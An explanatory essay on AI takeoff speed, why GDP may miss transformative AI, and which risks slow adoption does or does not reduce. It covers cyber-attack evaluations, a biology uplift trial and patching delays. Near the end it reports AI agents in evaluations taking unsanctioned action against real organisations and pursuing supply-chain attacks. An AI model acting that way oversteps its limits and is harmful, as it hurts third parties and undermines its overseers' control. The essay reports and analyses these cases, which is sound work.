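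They also disagreed about whether important inventions are preceded by versions that work almost as well. Yudkowsky pointed out that the first nuclear reactor had produced no useful power an hour before it became self-sustaining, and that the Wright brothers' earlier prototypes flew much worse than the one that succeeded. He argued that important inventions often come from small projects just outside the best-funded work. Christiano thought this happened mainly in fields that had attracted little investment. He expected companies to be spending so much on AI by the time it became dangerous that nobody could get far ahead with an inexpensive, unexpected breakthrough.

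Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to agree on a bet. Christiano suggested that world output would grow by 10 percent in a single year before any catastrophe, the same figure Nadella chose four years later. Yudkowsky agreed that such growth would look like the beginning of Christiano's scenario, provided that it wasn't a recovery from a pandemic. But Yudkowsky couldn't collect if he was right, because he predicted ordinary growth every year until a catastrophe that killed everyone.

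High GDP growth is therefore much stronger evidence for transformative AI than low growth is against it. A year of 10 percent growth that wasn't a rebound would be hard to explain without AI. Another year of 3 percent growth is what Yudkowsky expects and what Jones's weak links would produce, but it would also happen if AI turned out to be a disappointment.

Investment provided an earlier test of the two views. Christiano expected that, before the end, a company like Google would spend hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research, while chip makers expanded and bid up the price of everything they needed. He thought revenue would probably be in the trillions by then. Yudkowsky replied that his view more or less ruled this out. In 2026, four companies planned to spend over $700 billion on buildings and equipment, and memory chips were scarce and expensive. This is a good deal closer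 to Christiano's picture than to a cheap project nobody had noticed, although most of the money was for data centres with many uses and AI revenue was nowhere near trillions.

GDP has also influenced forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive. Kokotajlo has pointed out that if human-level AI comes in 2030, Christiano's slow takeoff implies that the world economy should double between 2025 and 2028, and again in 2029. No such boom was visible in 2026. Someone confident of a slow takeoff would conclude that human-level AI is further away, but Kokotajlo concluded that the takeoff would probably be fast. The growth figures fit both conclusions equally well.

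### Other ways to measure a takeoff

The post about housing and medicine ends with the question of which statistics would have shown computers replacing typists, since GDP didn't. Davidson would measure the tasks themselves. In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, he considered defining takeoff speed by how long annual GDP growth takes to rise from 5 percent to 30 percent. He set this aside because AI might improve explosively while bottlenecks delayed or limited its effect on GDP.

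He chose to measure the time between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that employers would profit from automating the tasks and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. He weighted each task by its economic value in 2020, which protects the measure from the Baumol effect because a task keeps its weight however cheap it becomes. He started at 20 percent because a single success, such as self-driving cars, might account for 5 percent, and because the world might already have been transformed by 50 percent.

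Davidson estimates how long takeoff will last from how much more effective compute developers need and how fast it grows. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by how efficiently software uses it. He guesses that developers need 10,000 times as much, though he finds anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. If AI did nothing to speed up its own development, effective compute would grow about threefold a year and takeoff would take eight years. His best guess falls to five years when AI helps with software, chips and the wider economy. Allowing for uncertainty in all the assumptions lowers the median to about three years, with a 10% chance of less than 0.8 years and a 10% chance of more than 12.5.

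For tasks in AI research and chip design alone, the median is just over four years. The figure is higher because those tasks may be easier to automate, so the measured period starts sooner.

Davidson acknowledges that the share of tasks AI can do is hard to measure, that new tasks keep appearing, and that the share depends on how much the AI costs. His model also can't predict when AI will become good at deceiving people, which might matter more for a point of no return than whether AI can do accounting.

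AI revenue is easier to observe, and one participant in a later debate about takeoff speeds suggested using it as evidence about takeoff, updated as revenue grows. Suppose someone who expects a fast takeoff thinks AI will be earning between $10 million and $10 trillion a year just before growth explodes, with each tenfold step equally likely. Revenue of $1 billion, about what general AI systems earned in 2023, ruled out a third of those possibilities. By the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI together had annualised revenue of more than $70 billion, which ruled out nearly two thirds. Another participant rejected the calculation because his belief in a fast takeoff concerned a kind of AI that didn't exist yet and implied nothing about how much today's systems would earn.

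Revenue can also be far below what AI is worth to its users, because competition pushes prices down. Davidson valued 1 percent of the world's cognitive work at about $500 billion a year. At that rate, sales of $70 billion would correspond to about 0.14 percent of cognitive work, in a year when Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research. Neither percentage reliably measures ability, but the gap between them suggests that the choice of measure matters a lot.

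| Measure | What it could show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Time from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | How quickly AI becomes able to replace people | Physical work, new tasks and abilities such as deception; hard to measure |
| Share of coding or AI research that AI does | Whether AI has begun to speed up its own development | How much faster the research goes; most figures come from AI companies |
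| Physical output of machines, chips and power stations | Growth of industrial and military capacity | Danger from software that runs on existing equipment |
| Energy use | Large-scale computing and manufacturing, even if nobody sells the results | Gains in efficiency, and what the energy is for |
| AI revenue | Whether customers find AI useful, long before GDP responds | Free, internal and secret uses; falling prices can hide rising use |
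| Interest rates | Whether investors expect a boom or a disaster | Anything investors haven't foreseen; rates also move for many other reasons |

Interest rates can reveal expectations because people who expect to be much richer soon, or to die soon, have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer higher rates to attract lenders. But this measure has the same weakness as GDP if there is a Baumol cap. In the earlier model of machines that build machines, the interest rate settles at 3 percent while the stock of machines keeps doubling, because people don't expect to consume much more next year.

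Physical output and energy use would reflect that growth in machines. They might also be better than revenue at detecting AI that nobody sells. In Kokotajlo's scenario, where the government requisitions computing centres, AI companies would lose the revenue those centres earned, but the centres' electricity use would hardly change.

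## Whether slow growth lowers the risk

Jones expects weak links to hold back growth for decades. In an interview for Stanford's business school, published by McDowell (2026), he recalls finding this reassuring at first, because if weak links also kept AI-designed viruses 20 or 30 years away, people would have time to prepare. Then he realised that weak links don't necessarily delay harm the way they delay benefits. He now says he is probably more worried than he was a year earlier.

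### Jones's broken chain

Getting the full benefit of a chain with 20 links requires strengthening nearly all of them, but breaking just one makes the chain useless. Jones concludes that an AI with superhuman programming skills could help a criminal do great damage long before AI had automated enough of the economy to speed up growth. His two examples are hacking the financial system and hacking a virology lab.

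The formula he uses for unlimited software can also show what happens when a task gets worse. The table applies it to an economy of 20 tasks that each start at 5 percent of GDP, assuming nobody changes jobs.

| What happens | Change in output, elasticity 0.3 | Change in output, elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One task becomes unlimited | +2% | +5% |
| 17 tasks become unlimited | +125% | +567% |
| One task falls by half | −8% | −5% |
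| One task falls by nine tenths | −65% | −31% |
| One task stops | −100% | −100% |

If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half, losing half of one task reduces output about as much as an unlimited supply of that task would increase it. The loss becomes much larger than the gain only when nearly all of the task is lost.

In the interview, Jones imagines someone setting every balance at a large bank to zero. Banks already keep accurate records, so perfect record-keeping would barely make their customers richer. Without any records, though, the bank couldn't pay wages or settle bills, and its customers' businesses might stop too.

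But banks keep copies of their records. An attacker would also have to destroy or corrupt the copies, and the harm would depend on how long the bank took to recover. Even a whole economy that stopped for a week would lose only about 2 percent of a year's output if everything worked again afterward. Jones's argument is strongest where there is no backup and no quick repair, as with a deadly virus that has already spread.

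### Attacks have weak links too

An attacker usually has to complete many steps, and failing at one can ruin the attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has built a simulated attack on a company network with 32 steps. If a model completes each step with probability p, and a single failure ends the attempt, then

chance of completing the attack = p^32.

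A model that succeeds at 90 percent of steps would complete the attack 3 percent of the time. At 95 percent it would complete 19 percent of attempts, and at 99 percent it would complete 72 percent.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish all 32 steps, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version finished in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed a second simulated attack, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10. By the formula, the success rate per step has to rise from about 96 to 98 percent for the overall rate to double from 3 to 6 in 10. Real models can often retry a step, so these percentages are only illustrative, but they show how a modest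 improvement per step can take a long attack from hopeless to practical.

Defenders can also stop an attack by catching it at any one step. If they had a 10 percent chance of noticing the intruder at each of the 32 steps, only 3 percent of attacks would go unnoticed. AISI notes that its simulations have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, and the model starts with access to the network. The results therefore show that AI can carry out a long attack by itself, but not how often it would succeed against a well-defended bank. But an attacker who could cheaply try hundreds of companies might not need a high success rate.

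OpenAI makes a stronger claim in *Path to Astra* (2026), which classifies GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's 2025 definition of that level covers models that can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The classification is OpenAI's own judgement, but it at least concerns defended systems.

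### The same months in the growth figures

Nobody could have detected these advances from US GDP. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task that leading models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. (AISI measures length much as METR does, but requires models to succeed 80 percent of the time instead of half.) At that rate, the length grows nearly sixfold in a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend, though AISI couldn't tell whether they marked the start of a faster one. US real GDP grew by about 2 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026.

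Quarterly growth was no better guide to the risk, because it swung widely while models' cyber abilities kept improving. BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) put third-quarter growth at 3.4 percent, and the revision Brown reported in November added 0.9 percentage points. That revision was larger than Federal Reserve economists' estimate of AI's entire contribution to first-quarter growth.

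This evidence shows that AI can become much better at a dangerous task in a year of ordinary growth, but it doesn't prove that a Baumol cap was holding growth down in 2026.

Greater AI capability hasn't necessarily led to much more harm. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes a sceptical argument that GPT-5.5 was about as good as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet GPT-5.5's launch brought no catastrophe. This counts against the more alarming predictions, but only a few months have passed, and developers still restrict what the public can do with their strongest models.

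### Novices in a biology laboratory

Jones also worries that somebody could use AI to design a virus deadlier than Ebola. Most designs might fail, but a person could ask for a hundred. If each had an independent 1 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 63 percent. He thinks the world has managed nuclear weapons partly because so few people can launch them, whereas many people might be able to use AI to design a virus.

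But somebody would still have to make the virus. The best evidence on whether AI helps beginners with this kind of laboratory work is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The study gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks to work alone on tasks that resemble the steps for producing a virus. Half could use only ordinary internet sources, and the rest could also use leading AI models from mid-2025 with the safety filters switched off.

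The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

AI did seem to help with parts of the work. The group with AI did better at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. The exception was the final step of molecular cloning, one of the three core tasks, where the models often suggested the wrong genetic sequences or materials. Help with nearly every step didn't raise the number of people who finished, which looks like a weak link on the attacker's side.

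The trial can't rule out a substantial benefit, because so few people in either group succeeded. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. We can also learn little from the study about experienced biologists or the models of 2026. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource, which suggests that many of their difficulties were with handling equipment rather than finding information.

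The laboratory trial and the cyber tests together suggest that the need for physical work may delay some dangers much more than others. An AI can repeat a failed attack on a computer network within minutes and at little cost, but laboratory work requires materials, practical skill and days of waiting for cells to grow.

### Slow repair

Defenders also have slow tasks. The UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) describes how officials used AI to search for security flaws in code that nine government organisations had published. In a month, they made 407 findings for £13,000 in AI usage fees, or about £32 each. Some were critical weaknesses that could have exposed data or let outsiders run their own programs on government systems.

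AI agents found possible flaws much faster than people could check them. Staff then had to decide which ones mattered, and write and review the repairs. They fixed all the critical flaws and found no sign that anyone had exploited them. But conditions were favourable, because specialists were available and the code had already received a good deal of scrutiny.

Hospitals are likely to be slower to install updates, because they can't just shut down a scanner or a patient record system, and an update that breaks something could harm patients. Microsoft released a repair for the flaw behind the WannaCry attack about two months before the attack hit British hospitals in May 2017, but many computers still didn't have it. NHS England later estimated that hospitals had cancelled more than 19,000 appointments because of the attack.

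A sector that is slow to adopt new technology can be easier to attack, even if it buys no AI. Better AI could write and test software fixes, but a hospital would still need someone to install them and take responsibility if they failed.

Early users of Mythos Preview may have about half a year to find and repair flaws before attackers can freely use a similar model. This estimate assumes that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision, continue to trail closed models by about as much as they have recently. AISI found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match the more recent jumps in capability.

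Legislation is even slower. The European Union took more than three years to turn its proposed AI Act into law. If the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, it would grow about 200-fold in three years. That is a long extrapolation from a short record. A legislature can also act faster in an emergency or pass a law that covers future models. But courts usually deal with harm after it has happened, and prosecution doesn't help much if the attacker is abroad or is an AI.

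### Why slow adoption might help

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, make the best-known case that there will be enough time to adapt. They argue that AI models improve faster than useful products can be built from them, and that people and organisations change how they work more slowly still. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and production around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous, partly because of regulation.

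Slow adoption could reduce risk. A hospital that tries an AI system in one department can find the system's faults before relying on it everywhere. Regulators can learn from early accidents, and people can keep the skills they need to take over if a system fails. An AI with bad aims would also control fewer important systems.

This argument depends on slow adoption, but GDP growth can be slow even when adoption is fast. In the economy of houses and code, everyone uses enormous amounts of code while growth falls towards zero. If measured growth stayed low because AI services had become almost free, AI might already be running most of the economy, and nobody would have gained any time. Before taking comfort in a low growth rate, we would need to know whether it came from slow adoption or from falling prices.

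Weak revenue would probably also slow AI by eventually leading investors to stop paying for larger data centres. If training runs stopped growing, progress would fall to about two fifths of its present pace, according to Cunningham and colleagues' figures. If cyber ability slowed in proportion, its doubling time would lengthen from 4.7 months to nearly a year, which would help defenders a good deal.

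Low revenue wouldn't remove the abilities models already have, and people could keep using open-weight models after their developers went bankrupt. Governments in an arms race might keep funding AI after private investors stopped. A company short of money might also cut safety testing or release a model too early. I expect the effect of less computing power to outweigh these effects, but nobody has measured either.

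Waiting also has drawbacks. Conversable Economist suggests that AI's contribution to medicine might matter more to people than its effect on growth. If slow clinical trials and hospitals delayed new vaccines and treatments, people would also be less protected against an engineered virus.

### Which risks depend on wide use

Slow adoption can reduce only the risks that grow with adoption.

| Risk | What it requires | Effect of slow adoption |
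|---|---|---|
| Sudden mass unemployment | Many employers replacing people with AI | Gives workers and governments time to adjust |
| AI failures in hospitals or power grids | Institutions that rely on AI | Keeps early failures small |
| Domination through automated industry | Very large numbers of factories and robots | Helps only if the industrial loop is slow too |
| Cyberattack | One capable model and some computing power | Little direct effect; slow repairs may make it worse |
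| Engineered pandemic | A capable model, a laboratory and the skill to use it | Little direct effect; laboratory work is a separate obstacle |
| AI acting against its developers' wishes | One model, perhaps before its release | Almost none before release |

AISI has experienced the last of these itself. In 2026 it disclosed that AI agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". It later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people then use. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The real incident happened during testing, so it did not depend on hospitals or banks adopting AI.

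Narayanan and Kapoor don't rely on slow adoption to stop deliberate misuse. They want governments to make society more resilient, and they point out that defenders can use AI to find flaws before attackers do. They also favour protections outside the AI model, such as email filters that block fraudulent messages whether a person or an AI wrote them. This is sensible advice for attacks that resemble familiar ones, but it is riskier for a new virus, because a single failure could kill millions.

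A long period of slow growth might still give governments time to reduce these risks. Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance, in its summary of a talk about Jones and Tonetti's model, mentions a 75-year delay before explosive growth, which may leave humanity time to deal with AI's existential risks. That may be true of dangers that arrive with explosive growth, but a cyberattack or an engineered virus could come much earlier, as Jones now stresses.

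Jones also argues that governments can afford to do much more. In his slides, he values preventing one death at $10 million, similar to the figures US agencies use. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over 20 years, that is about 5 percent of GDP a year. He admits that this simple calculation ignores whether the spending would work, which could change the answer greatly. But he thinks $100 billion a year for safety, about a third of 1 percent of US GDP, would be easy to justify.

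A slow-growing economy could afford that spending. But even with the money, it would take time to get enough people to check AI's findings or update hospital computers, so the spending would have to start well before the danger was obvious. AI companies have too little reason to pay for this work, because most of the harm would fall on other people. Jones raises the possibility of taxing AI chips to fund safety work, which would also slow the build-out a little.
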